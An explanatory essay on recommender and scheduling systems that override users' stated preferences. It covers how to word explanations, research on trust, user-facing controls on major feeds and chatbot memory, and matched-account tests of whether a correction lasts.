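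| No option met the request | "No other times were available." | "You asked for no meetings before 10:00, but Bob and Chris have no later 90 minutes in common on Tuesday. You can meet both at 9:00, meet both for an hour at 14:00, or meet Bob alone at 13:00. Your rule still applies to other meetings." |
| The operator's aim | "Because you looked at similar shoes." | "Promoted. You asked to see less leather. This pair is first because the shop is promoting it. Without the promotion, a canvas pair would come first. Your request still applies to our other suggestions. Hide promotions that go against it?" |

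Most of the poor wordings are true in some sense. The shopper did look at similar shoes, and the 9:00 slot did reflect Alice's learned preferences. Designers can test a wording by asking whether it would also fit the opposite choice. "Based on your preferences" would fit Thursday at 14:00 as well as Tuesday at 9:00, so it can't explain why the recommender ranked one above the other.

"No other times were available" fails in a different way, because it is false. Alice could have had other times by shortening the meeting or leaving out Chris. If the reason Chris is away in the early afternoon is private, the assistant can just say he is unavailable, much as EXPRES can leave out colleagues' names.

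The third row covers a mistake by the software. The wording needs more care when the user may have misjudged her own wants, because the system can only guess at the cause. "We noticed that you actually like early meetings" makes a claim about Alice's mind based on a few choices. It would be better to describe what she did and ask about it: "You asked for no meetings before 10:00, but you have booked four early calls with the Singapore office yourself. Should the rule leave those out?" She can then answer yes or no, or say that those calls were an exception, without having to dispute a claim about her character.

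The better wordings are long for a phone screen. The first sentence or two can appear beside the item and the rest after a tap, as long as the visible part includes the instruction and the cause. If the cause is that the item was promoted, the word "promoted" should be visible without a tap.

### What happens to trust when people are disappointed

No experiment in this section tested these wordings or any explanation for breaking an explicit instruction. The closest is Kizilcec's study of students who got lower grades than they expected.

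The students were taking an online course in which they graded their own essay and several of their classmates'. An algorithm then adjusted the grades that classmates gave, to correct for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to one of three explanations. The shortest gave the grade and said it came from their peers. The medium one added that the grade had been adjusted for the peers' bias and accuracy, and explained how. The longest also showed the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

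He then asked students how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a student as disappointed if the grade she gave her own essay was more than two points above the one she received.

| Explanation | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among other students |
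|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the short explanation, disappointed students trusted the grading much less than the others did. This difference disappeared with the medium explanation but returned with the long one. Kizilcec draws on procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. The original grades in the long explanation may have reminded students of their disappointing result, or simply confused them. Students reported understanding the system better after the medium explanation than after the long one.

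The gap closed partly because trust was 0.70 higher among the disappointed students with the medium explanation, and partly because it was 0.48 lower among the other students (3.70 instead of 4.18). Kizilcec concludes that transparency made no difference to students whose expectations were met, so the 0.48 difference may be due to chance. The exact size of the 0.70 difference is also uncertain, because only 30 to 39 students saw each explanation and they were split between the two groups.

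The result supports explaining the procedure to people after an unwelcome surprise, and Kizilcec suggests offering more information at that point. The result is weaker evidence for keeping explanations short. The long version added raw grades, which students may have found painful to see, while an extra line for Alice would show her a later slot she could choose. An unexpected grade also differs from a broken instruction, because the students had not asked for a particular grade.

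### Trust over a longer session

Trust can also change as people use a system. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 people to label passages of an interview transcript with a program that learned from their corrections. Some saw the words and punctuation that had led the program to each label, and the others saw only the labels. Participants rated their trust several times during the 60- to 90-minute task.

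Trust rose at first among people who saw explanations, then fell back to about its starting level, while it declined among people who didn't see them. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants' comments suggest why the patterns differed, though the researchers describe in detail only the four participants whose comments were the most revealing. People with explanations talked mostly about how well the program was doing. One became more confident as it improved, then decided he had been too optimistic when it began making mistakes. People without explanations kept saying that they couldn't tell how it worked.

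If this holds more widely, a designer should not expect explanations to keep trust high. The explanations gave people something to judge, and people judged less favourably when the program seemed to get worse. A good explanation should allow that. An explanation that kept Alice's trust high while her assistant broke one rule after another would be against her interests.

### Giving reasons against

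A recommender usually explains only why the user might like an item. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, tested adding a reason not to choose it. Their method looks for reasons that favour the alternatives but not the recommended item. If the recommended red phone lacks the long-lasting battery of the green one, the battery is a reason against the red phone. In simulations with a course recommender, the method found at least one reason against the recommended course for 85% of recommendations. A stricter version, which required the reason to favour every alternative, never found one.

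The researchers then showed 31 students a mock shop selling smartphones. Each student chose a phone after seeing one reason for each recommendation, and chose again after seeing one reason for and one against. Most students agreed that the second version gave them more confidence in the recommendations and in their own choice. Some wrote that they expected a shop to steer them, and that negative points made the shop seem fairer.

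After seeing the reasons against, 45% of the students changed their choice. This suggests the extra information mattered, but everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some students might have switched phones even if the researchers had only asked them to choose again.

When a recommendation violates a stated preference, the system doesn't need to search for a reason against it, because the user has already supplied one. For example, "This breaks your morning rule" is a reason against 9:00 that favours every slot after 10:00. If the system lists the slot's advantages but leaves this out, it is selling the slot in the way that made the students in Polleti and colleagues' study suspicious.

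### The limits of the research on explanations

These three experiments are small, and larger reviews of the field don't give a clear answer. Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed 217 studies in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* and noted that researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation good. An explanation can help people make better decisions or persuade them to make a particular one.

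In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 158 user studies from 124 papers published between 2017 and 2022. They couldn't combine the results statistically because the studies evaluated explanations too differently. They also found that most results came from particular groups who might not represent the people who use the recommenders. For instance, findings from students may not apply to a recommender with many older users.

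Wardatzky and colleagues looked at what participants did in some studies that claimed to test scrutability, which means whether users can tell the system that it is wrong. They found that these studies had instead measured how much control people felt they had. People may feel in control because they can see an "undo" button, whether or not pressing it changes anything.

### Empty reasons that reassure

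The medium explanation in Kizilcec's experiment mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few students are likely to have known what that meant, yet disappointed students who read the explanation reported more trust. It also said that the method corrected for harsh markers, and Kizilcec thinks this claim of fairness may have been necessary. The experiment didn't test the two separately, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the useful information and how much from authoritative-sounding technical language.

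In Polleti and colleagues' experiment, the explanation method used only product facts and the recommender's output, so its reasons had no connection with how the recommender chose the phones. Students were divided on whether the reasons against a phone helped them understand why it was recommended, but most still reported more confidence. Their confidence may have been justified, since facts about a battery can help someone choose a phone regardless of why the shop recommended it. However, an increase in trust is not evidence that people have learned why the system made a recommendation.

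Not every empty explanation satisfies users. In Zehtabi and colleagues' study, an apology that said only that the algorithm had generated the result barely raised satisfaction. People seem to want at least the form of a reason. A specific but irrelevant reason is therefore more dangerous than a vague one, because the user has less cause to ask for more.

A designer can test whether satisfaction is a good measure of an explanation by giving some users the true explanation and others a fluent one that names an irrelevant cause. If both groups are equally satisfied, satisfaction is the wrong measure. It would be more useful to ask users what they would change to get a different result, then check whether that change works. Someone who has read that her browsing put leather shoes first would try clearing her history, but if a promotion was responsible, the shoes would stay first.

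### Explanations chosen because they raise clicks

An operator may also choose explanations according to what they get people to do. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes Bart, a system Spotify tested on its home page. The page arranges music in rows called shelves, each with a heading that explains why the music is there. Bart is a bandit, like the systems described earlier that experiment with activities or meeting times, but it learns which combinations of music and explanation work best.

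For each item it shows, Bart records the shelf, the context and whether the user played the music. The context can include the user's region, age group and recent listening, and the time of day. A model uses these records to predict whether someone will play an item when it is shown with a given explanation. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* reports that personalising explanations in this way improved the ranking and how often people played something from a list.

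Spotify's patent on the method, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, gives click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples of satisfaction. Neither measures whether the user understood why the music was recommended. McInerney and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they ended their talk by asking whether their reward approximates user satisfaction.

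The risk is small on a music page, where a heading that gets people to press play may just describe the music well. It is larger when the explanation has to admit a violation. Suppose Alice's assistant has three true statements about the 9:00 slot: everyone can attend, it is the earliest date, and it breaks her rule because the rule has lost weight. People accept such a slot 70% of the time after reading the first statement, 60% after the second and 20% after the third. An ε-greedy bandit with ε at 0.1 that learns from acceptance will eventually show the first statement about 93% of the time and the admission about 3% of the time, even though nobody has told it to hide violations.

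Users may not notice when an explanation is persuading them. Wardatzky and colleagues describe a study in which explanations matched to people's personalities got them to engage with films that hadn't interested them before. In another, participants were poor at judging which kind of explanation would persuade them most.

Operators can still test explanations. They can first settle the content, using the cause that attribution found, and then run an experiment to choose the length, layout or phrasing. The reward for an explanation should also be lower if the user accepts the item but soon cancels the meeting, returns the shoes or repeats her instruction. Phrasing can still make the same facts more or less noticeable, so someone should read the winning versions before the operator adopts them.

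### True reasons that don't suit the user

An explanation can also name a real feature of an item that the user doesn't care about or has avoided. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) calls these preference-inconsistent explanations. In one example, a system recommends a prison drama to someone who likes warm, comforting films. The film has themes of hope that might appeal to her. The explanation instead praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which is accurate but gives her no reason to watch it.

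Wang's system, PURE, addresses this by choosing the evidence before a language model writes anything. It searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking items to features such as authors and genres, for paths that connect the recommended item to the user's history. PURE favours paths that match the user's interests and penalises very general features, which link so many items that they reveal little about any one person. It also avoids choosing several paths that make the same point. The language model then turns the five best paths into an explanation.

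Wang measured two kinds of error on data about books, films and local businesses. The factual error rate is the share of features in an explanation that the item doesn't have. The preference error rate is the share that the user's history doesn't support. A feature counts as supported if the user has praised it in a review, or if it is similar enough in meaning to features they have praised. Wang compared PURE with several systems, including MAPLE and G-Refer, which also uses a knowledge graph.

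| System | Books: factual | Books: preference | Films: factual | Films: preference | Businesses: factual | Businesses: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 29.5% | 42.1% | 25.5% | 38.5% | 32.4% | 35.9% |
| G-Refer | 11.2% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 31.5% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| PURE | 9.8% | 16.8% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

G-Refer's explanations of books were nearly as accurate as PURE's, but almost half of the features they mentioned had no support in the reader's history, which checking facts alone would have missed. When Wang limited PURE to features directly attached to the item, factual errors on books fell slightly, to 9.1%, but preference errors doubled to 34.5%.

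The preference measure counts a feature as an error when there is no sign that the user likes it, even if there is no sign that she dislikes it. That could include an unfamiliar feature she would have loved. To check the measure, Wang had graduate students compare 450 pairs of explanations from PURE and G-Refer after reading a summary of each user's past reviews. The measure matched the majority's choice on 74.5% of film pairs, 80.4% of book pairs and 84.2% of business pairs. In a separate comparison, people found PURE's explanations more helpful and convincing than those of G-Refer or MAPLE in 52% to 65% of cases. The students in the first comparison were judging for strangers, so it is unclear how the users themselves would have reacted.

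PURE selects reasons that suit the user, which may not be the ones that determined the recommendation. This is a serious limit when a recommendation violates the user's stated preferences. If a promotion places a diet video in someone's feed, a system like PURE might explain that the video includes recipes from a cuisine she loves. That would be true and would match her preferences, but it would hide both the promotion and her request. Wang distinguishes his aim from faithfulness to the model, which is the goal of systems such as Sani and colleagues' FIRE.

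To explain why an item was recommended, a designer can use attribution to find the features that affected the result, then mention only those that matter to the user. The explanation still has to say that the item goes against her request, even though she won't like hearing it.

### How much detail to give

Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s explained their advice by listing the rules they had applied. Nunes and Jannach note that non-experts often found these explanations hard to understand, so in many cases they were used only for debugging. A full attribution record has the same problem, because a table of feature values and weights is useful to an auditor but not to Alice.

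But a short explanation can omit the wrong thing. If the assistant cuts one sentence from the recency wording, the sentence about the rule losing weight is the easiest to remove, since the message still reads well without it. Alice would then learn why 9:00 came first this time, but not that it will happen more often. It would be better to drop the detail about Thursday, which she can see in the list.

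ICEE's follow-up questions can keep the first message short without withholding anything. Below a 9:00 proposal, the assistant could offer "Which choices counted?" and "What would keep my rule?". The assistant should answer these from the stored record rather than link to a general page about how recommendations work. If most people ask the same follow-up question, its answer probably belongs in the first message.

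How often the system explains itself matters as well as how long each explanation is. Someone who asked for fewer diet videos doesn't need a paragraph every time one appears. A short label can link to the full explanation, and the system can send a message only when the reason for showing the videos changes or it has stopped applying the user's request.

### When an explanation can't replace compliance

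To write "You asked for fewer diet videos" beside a diet video, the system must have stored the request and recognised the topic, so it could have left the video out. The same is true of Alice's 9:00 slot whenever a later time is free. If the instruction was firm and the system had an option that complied, it should have followed the instruction, and explaining why it didn't is in effect reporting a fault. The operator should also fix the fault, because repeating the explanation would show that the operator knew about the problem and left it in place.

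Sometimes the explanation also comes too late to help. If the assistant has already booked the 9:00 meeting and invited everyone, Alice has to choose between attending and asking two colleagues to move. Someone who excluded diet videos while recovering from an eating disorder may see a video's thumbnail before she reads its label. No wording can undo that harm, so the system should err on the side of removing too much.

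Explanations are appropriate when the system can't comply, the request was soft, or a classifier made a mistake. They are also useful before a decision. If the assistant lists an early slot below the times that comply, it can give the reason in the same line: "There is also a 9:00 slot, which would break your morning rule but is the last time the client is free." The assistant books that slot only if Alice chooses it.

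Kizilcec's results suggest that people accept an unwelcome outcome more readily when they learn that the procedure was fair. This doesn't help the operator if the procedure was unfair. If α shrinks with every interaction, an accurate explanation might read: "Your morning rule lost weight because you booked ten lunches." Alice would understand it and would be right to object. A designer who drafts such explanations before release can find rules like this one and change them instead of softening the wording.

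## Letting users see and correct what the system has learned

Alice can't object to lunch bookings weakening her morning rule unless she knows it is happening, and most software gives her no reason to suspect it. An alarm set for 7:00 stays at 7:00 however often its owner presses snooze, and Alice may well expect a calendar rule to behave the same way.

### Why a learned change looks like disobedience

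Alice took three early meetings because her colleagues had no other time free, but the assistant treated her choices as training examples. If she doesn't know this, a 9:00 proposal suggests to her that the assistant has lost or ignored her instruction. She may repeat it, which won't help if the assistant still has the instruction and has only reduced its weight. She won't think to tell the assistant to disregard those three bookings, which would have made the afternoon slot the top suggestion again.

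In *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes suspected that many users of social media feeds did not know the feeds were personalised. They also described a shopper who buys a present for someone else and then gets recommendations as if the present reflected her own tastes. A shopper who knows that her purchases shape her recommendations can at least guess what went wrong.

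An earlier study of Facebook supports their suspicion. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 users and found that 25 did not know an algorithm was filtering their feed. Participants often blamed missing posts on their friends' decisions or habits. The researchers then showed participants what Facebook had left out. They ended up about as satisfied as before, but they became more active on the site and felt more in control. The sample was small, and more people have probably heard of feed algorithms since then. But people who know that an algorithm exists may still not know which of their actions it counts.

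Following an account can cause a similar misunderstanding. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a June 2026 essay, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, that following used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed but "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. People who follow a friend and then rarely see that friend's posts may reasonably think the app ignored their instruction.

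People may also hesitate to use a setting they know about. Berry and colleagues found that PTIME's users were reluctant to change settings when the software couldn't show them the effect. That was sensible, since moving one criterion to a different group could alter many of the 28 numbers behind the ranking. If the assistant has saved the options from last week's requests, it can help by ranking them again under the new setting and showing Alice which meetings would have come first.

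### The thermostat that learned from every adjustment

In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied the same problem in people's homes. They interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating schedule from the adjustments a household makes. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks.

Each adjustment to the Nest thermostat changed the temperature immediately and could also change the schedule. If someone turns up the heating because a guest is cold, for example, the thermostat may treat this as evidence that the household likes warmer evenings. Participants liked the Nest overall, but found its intelligent features less useful and intuitive than they had expected. This was partly because the Nest couldn't detect why they had made an adjustment, and partly because they had trouble understanding how it worked. Some developed workarounds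 to avoid unwanted results.

Yang and Newman suggested what they called exception flagging, which lets people mark an action the system should not learn from. Alice's assistant could offer a "just this once" box when she books a meeting. If the box appeared with every booking, she would soon stop noticing it. It would be better to show it only when a booking conflicts with a preference she has stated, which might happen three times a month.

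### Acting for the algorithm's benefit

People who know that a system learns from them may change their behaviour to influence it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later.

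This can be a rational choice. Suppose a video is worth 1 to a user, but she expects that watching it will bring five similar ones, each worth -0.3 to her because it would annoy her. Watching would leave her worse off by 0.5, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. A recommender that treats the skip as dislike learns something false about her taste, even though it correctly learns that she doesn't want a feed full of such videos.

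Strategic behaviour doesn't always mislead the system. If a user presses "like" because she wants more of something, the press is close to a stated preference and may predict what she wants better than an absent-minded view. But the log doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of behaviour. An engineer who gives all views the same weight will misread the strategic ones, and their number may change whenever a rumour spreads about how the algorithm works.

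Users can also act on theories that are wrong. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a 2016 study of Facebook by Eslami and colleagues, identified ten such folk theories and found that users made plans that depended on them. On Threads, people began addressing posts to the algorithm before Meta had built Dear Algo, a feature that acts on such posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the posts inspired the feature, according to Technology Magazine.

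A control with a clear effect reduces the need for such guesswork. If someone can watch one renovation video and tell the feed not to add more, she doesn't have to act uninterested in it.

### A profile the user can read

The most familiar way to show users what a system has learned is a profile that lists the system's inferences and lets users change them. It takes up no attention until someone opens it, but many people never will. There has also been little research on this kind of control. Jannach and colleagues note that only seven of the more than 200 papers on explanations that Nunes and Jannach reviewed focused on letting users correct the system.

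For a large feed, the profile is hard to write. Mosseri explains that ranking systems represent posts as coordinates on a kind of map, where similar posts are close together. A photo of an actor's outfit might be near a video by his stylist and the topic "men's fashion". Until recently, the system had only the coordinates. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, which users can read and change.

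However, the description may not match what determines the ranking. If the user removes "men's fashion", the stylist's video may still appear if it also belongs to a cluster labelled "celebrity news". The profile would look correct to her but omit one of the reasons for the recommendation. An auditor can check for this mismatch by removing a topic and measuring how far the scores of related posts fall.

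The word "remove" is also ambiguous. Someone who deletes "dieting" from a list of inferred interests might mean "I was never interested in this" or "I do watch these videos, but I want you to stop showing them". The first corrects a description, so the system should discard the inference but may learn from later behaviour. The second is an instruction, which the system should keep following even if the user watches another diet video. Separate buttons for "I'm not interested in this" and "Don't recommend this" could let users indicate which they mean.

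Separating what the user said from what the system inferred makes the profile easier to interpret. Alice's might look like this:

| You told us | We inferred |
|---|---|
| No meetings before 10:00 (entered 3 March, no end date) | You prefer the earliest available date (from 14 bookings) |
| Location matters more than length (entered 3 March) | You prefer video calls on Fridays (from 6 bookings) |

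Separate columns for what the user told the assistant and what it inferred take only a few more seconds to read, and they show her which entries she can trust to stay the same. This layout fails if the assistant puts its own interpretation, such as "prefers afternoons", under "You told us", because a mistaken interpretation would then look like something she said. Tapping "OK" on an inferred preference shouldn't move it into the first column either, unless the assistant has made clear that this will turn it into a rule.

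### Warning Alice before her rule gives way

A profile helps only users who look at it. A change notice reaches users when a change is about to take effect, so the designer has to decide which changes are worth a message. If PTIME had reported every adjustment to its 28 weights, few users would have read the messages. It is better to send a notice when a change would put a different option first and go against something the user has said.

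In Alice's earlier example, the assistant can see this coming. After nine interactions, it can calculate that one more will put the 9:00 slot ahead. It could then send this message:

> **Your morning rule is about to lose effect**
>
> You asked for no meetings before 10:00. After your next booking, an early slot could rank above an afternoon slot later in the week, because the rule loses weight with each booking and you took the earliest date on 4, 11 and 19 May.
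>
> Keep the rule · Let it change · Those three bookings were exceptions
>
> If you don't answer, the rule will stay as it is.

The notice states the consequence before the reason and lists the evidence so that Alice can challenge it. The third button lets her say that she had no later option on those dates. If she presses it, the assistant can refit the weights without the three bookings. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, and the afternoon slot stays ahead however small α becomes. "Keep the rule" should also stop the decay, or she will soon get the same message again.

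An assistant that records which options were available could leave the three forced bookings out of its estimate without sending this notice or asking her anything.

The last line of the message makes it a request for confirmation, because the rule changes only if Alice agrees. If the line read "This will take effect on Monday unless you object", the message would be an ordinary notice, and Alice could lose her rule by missing it.

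The better choice depends on how likely the change is to be right. Suppose a notice costs her 0.1 in attention and a question costs 0.5, and she overlooks 40% of both. She corrects any mistake in the ones she reads. Let p be the probability that she really wants the change, and use the earlier costs of 2 for keeping a stale rule and 8 for wrongly dropping a valid one. The expected losses are:

- notice: 0.1 + 0.4 × 8(1 − p)
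- request for confirmation: 0.5 + 0.4 × 2p

Asking for confirmation and giving notice are equally good at p = 0.7. The assistant should ask when p is lower, but a notice is enough when p is higher and the preference is soft. If wrongly dropping the rule carries a penalty of 40, as when the assistant books meetings without asking, p has to exceed about 0.93 before a notice is better. The assistant should always ask before changing a firm instruction.

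Requests for confirmation fail when they arrive too often, because people press whichever button closes the window and the system records a careless tap as a deliberate choice. The number of requests also grows with the number of preferences the system tracks. If each preference has a 2% chance per month of reaching the point where it would change the ranking, 40 preferences produce about one request a month, while 1,000 inferred topics produce 20. A feed therefore can't request confirmation for every topic, but it can for the few a user has expressly restricted.

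### Undoing something the system has learned

A history lets users see what changed and undo it. An entry might read "11 May: early dates gained weight after you booked Tuesday at 9:00", with an undo button beside it. Users can ignore the history while everything is going well, but it takes a lot of attention when something goes wrong. Someone who takes 50 actions a day will have 1,500 entries after a month, so the history needs to group them by their effect. When Alice opens an unwanted 9:00 proposal, she should be able to see the few choices that contributed most to it.

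Deleting one action may not undo its consequences. Suppose the shopper in Jannach and colleagues' example buys a toy as a present, and the shop then recommends more toys. She looks at two of them out of curiosity. If she later deletes the purchase, those two clicks remain, although she made them only because of the recommendations. The history should show that the clicks resulted from the purchase and offer to remove them as well. For a small learner like PTIME, the software can also refit the model on the remaining choices.

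An undo button can mislead people if it only removes an entry from the display. Its label should make clear whether the button deletes the record, stops the system from using it, or only reduces its influence.

### What users of the main feeds could control in late 2026

Several large platforms now let people describe what they want. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, compares tools from Threads, Instagram and TikTok. The table also includes Facebook's.

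| Control | What the user can enter | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Dear Algo | A written request in a public post | Her own requests |
| Threads, Your Algo | A private request for more or less of a topic | Her own requests |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics, typed in her own words | A summary of inferred interests |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics to add or remove, and written requests | A list of inferred interests |
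| TikTok, Manage Topics | Slider positions for set topics, and keywords to filter out | The set topics and what they include |

Dear Algo requires a public post, so someone who asks to see fewer diet videos also tells her followers. Meta presents this as an advantage, because people can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feeds. That may work well for requests about basketball, but not for those about an illness or an eating disorder. Your Algo, which Threads added in June 2026, keeps requests private. According to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026), it also lets the user choose whether a request lasts one, three or at most seven days, and manage requests from both tools in one place.

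Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine that the app rejects Dear Algo requests mainly when users ask for more of something it doesn't allow or recommend, or for something on which it has too few posts. Threads labels the posts it adds in response to a request, so a user who asks for more basketball can see that the request worked. When a user asks for less of something, there are no added posts to label. A short count in the settings, such as "12 posts left out today", would give that user similar evidence.

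Instagram's tool shows users more of what the system has inferred. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated June 2026) describes an AI-written summary of the topics that influence a user's recommendations. She can ask for more or less of a topic, and the change applies across Feed, Reels and Explore. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", which she can tap to change her preferences without having to remember a settings page.

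But the tool doesn't accept every kind of request. In *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, Bell (2026) reported that users couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Mosseri wrote that topics were only a start and that Instagram was working on requests for people, moods and types of content. According to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026), users still wanted a chronological feed of people they follow. They can't ask for that by listing topics, because such a feed depends on who posted something and when.

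Instagram promises that recommendations will "adapt" to a user's requests, but its announcement gives no rule for cases where her behaviour contradicts them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes predictions based on the accounts and content she has recently followed, liked or engaged with. The system may therefore weigh her request for less of a topic against a week of watching it.

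*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language and applies them immediately in the main feed and in Reels. The tool may also show a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The answer could resolve a common ambiguity, since a person might reject a cooking video because of the recipe, the presenter or the mention of weight loss. The question appears while the person still remembers the reason, but answering it interrupts their browsing.

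*Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user adds an interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period. Without this boost, a new topic might rank below established ones because the user has little history with it. Meta AI (2022) described a similar imbalance when it introduced "Show more" and "Show less". The new buttons supplied far fewer examples than likes and other interactions, which generated billions. The user should know when the boost ends, because whether the topic stays may then depend on her behaviour.

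TikTok's Manage Topics has sliders for categories such as sports, travel and food, and an information button that explains what each category includes. "Creative arts", for instance, covers painting, drawing and graphic design, so a user can't use that slider to see less of one without the others. Keyword filters are more precise, and since 2025 TikTok has used AI to extend them to related words. Ammon News gives the example of a filter for "remodeling" that also covers "renovation". Users don't have to think of every synonym, but they should be able to see the added words in case the filter removes something they want.

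These tools add to many older ones. Meta's *User Control* lists twelve ways to customise what appears in feeds across its apps, though some work only in certain apps or regions. Some are also stronger than others. Pressing "Not interested" gives feedback that may influence recommendations, while a list of hidden words removes matching posts. A vegetarian can hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain "steak", but a video of a steak with no caption could still appear.

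Meta also has to make people aware that the controls exist. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would open Your Algorithm when a user pulled down on the feed or swiped up on a Reel. He said Instagram wanted the tool to feel "more present and useful", as Social Media Today reported, and that some of the ideas might not work. Outsiders can measure how much any of these controls changes a feed, and for how long.

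### What chatbots show of their memory

A chatbot with memory can hold a user's instructions, inferences about the user and old conversations. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it gave users separate settings for saved memories and chat history. Saved memories are details that the user has asked ChatGPT to remember or that it has stored on its own. Users can read them in a list and delete them one by one, and a "Memory updated" message appears in the conversation when ChatGPT saves one. With chat history switched on, ChatGPT can also draw on earlier conversations, including details that aren't in the list.

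ChatGPT's list of saved memories can be accurate without being complete, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. Suppose Alice's saved memories include "no meetings before 10", but she has also spent several weeks asking about early trains. If ChatGPT then suggests a 9:00 meeting, the list won't show her whether those conversations influenced the suggestion. She can turn off the use of chat history, but she would then lose everything else useful that ChatGPT had picked up from it. To remove a detail fully, she has to delete both the saved memory and the conversation it came from, because the memory can outlast the conversation.

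Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in September 2025. Claude writes a summary of what it remembers, which users can read and change, either by editing it or by telling Claude what to focus on or ignore. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, which makes it less likely that a preference for blunt feedback on a business plan will affect advice about a wedding speech.

A summary is easier to read than a long list, but it can lose the exact wording of an instruction. If Alice says "no meetings before 10, except calls with Singapore", the summary "Alice generally prefers later meetings" turns a firm rule into a mild preference. She might approve it because it sounds like her, without noticing the difference. The assistant should therefore keep her instructions word for word, with their dates, and summarise only what it has inferred.

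Chatbots could use the same notices that a calendar does. Before replacing "prefers Socratic discussion" with "wants direct answers", an assistant could mention the change in one line and offer to keep the old preference. It wouldn't need to announce every detail it learns, such as the name of the user's dog. But when it uses a remembered detail that the user can't see in any list, it should be able to show her the conversation where it learned that detail. Otherwise she may find out what it has inferred only when it gives her an answer she didn't want.

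## Testing whether a correction lasts

A profile can list "dieting" as removed while diet videos keep appearing in the feed. Testing a correction requires comparing what the system recommends afterward with what it would have recommended without the correction, for as long as the correction should last. Trattner wants auditors to check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline.

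### A test with matched accounts

1. Create two accounts with the same history, and choose at random which one will make the correction.
2. Use both accounts in the same way for a baseline period, until the unwanted topic takes up a steady and similar share of each feed.
3. Make one correction on one account. Save the exact wording of the control, and check that the platform recorded the request.
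4. Keep using both accounts in the same ordinary way, without repeating the correction.
5. Record what both feeds show until the promised period ends. A 30-day pause needs 30 days, and an exclusion "until further notice" needs several months.

The tester has to decide in advance what the accounts do when an unwanted video appears. If the accounts skip every one, the test is easier to pass than it should be, because real people sometimes watch. A second pair of accounts could watch one such video a week, to test whether watching one cancels the request. Whoever labels the videos by topic shouldn't know which account they came from.

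A scheduling assistant is easier to test because its designer can copy its entire state and send the same requests to both copies. The test should count bookings as well as days. In the earlier example, the 9:00 slot overtook the afternoon slot only after the tenth interaction, so a test with five bookings would have missed this. The test should also include requests unrelated to mornings, such as lunches, to see whether they weaken Alice's rule. Each test request needs a free slot after 10:00, because otherwise a violation might only show that no allowed slot was available.

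### Four measures and a worked example

- The violation rate is the share of items shown that go against the correction.
- The reduction against control is 1 − (violation rate with the correction ÷ rate without it).
- The time until return is how long the topic takes to regain a chosen share of its level in the control feed, such as half.
- The collateral loss is how much wanted content has disappeared, compared with the control feed.

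Suppose diet videos fill 12% of both feeds during the baseline period. The user of one account then asks not to see them.

| | Control feed | Corrected feed | Reduction against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Week 1 | 12% | 3% | 75% |
| Week 2 | 12% | 5% | 58% |
| Week 3 | 12% | 7% | 42% |
| Week 4 | 12% | 9% | 25% |

A test on the first day would have shown a 75% reduction, but not the rebound that followed. The topic rose above half its old level in week three, and by week four it had regained two thirds of what it lost. Averaging over the whole month also hides the rebound, because a control that halved the topic and kept it there would give the same 50% reduction.

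The control feed matters because topics also become more or less common for reasons other than the correction. If diet videos had also fallen to 9% in the control feed by week four, the correction would no longer be having any effect. If they had risen to 18% there, 9% in the corrected feed would still be a 50% reduction.

A test should separately measure collateral loss, meaning wanted items that the correction removes. If recipes make up 20% of the control feed but only 14% of the corrected one, the user has lost 30% of the recipes she wanted.

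The passing threshold depends on what the user asked for. A sustained 75% reduction, from 12% to 3%, would be a good result if the user asked to see fewer diet videos, but 3% is too high even in the first week if they asked to see none. A classifier that catches 95% of diet videos would bring 12% down to 0.6%, so its mistakes couldn't explain the other 2.4 percentage points.

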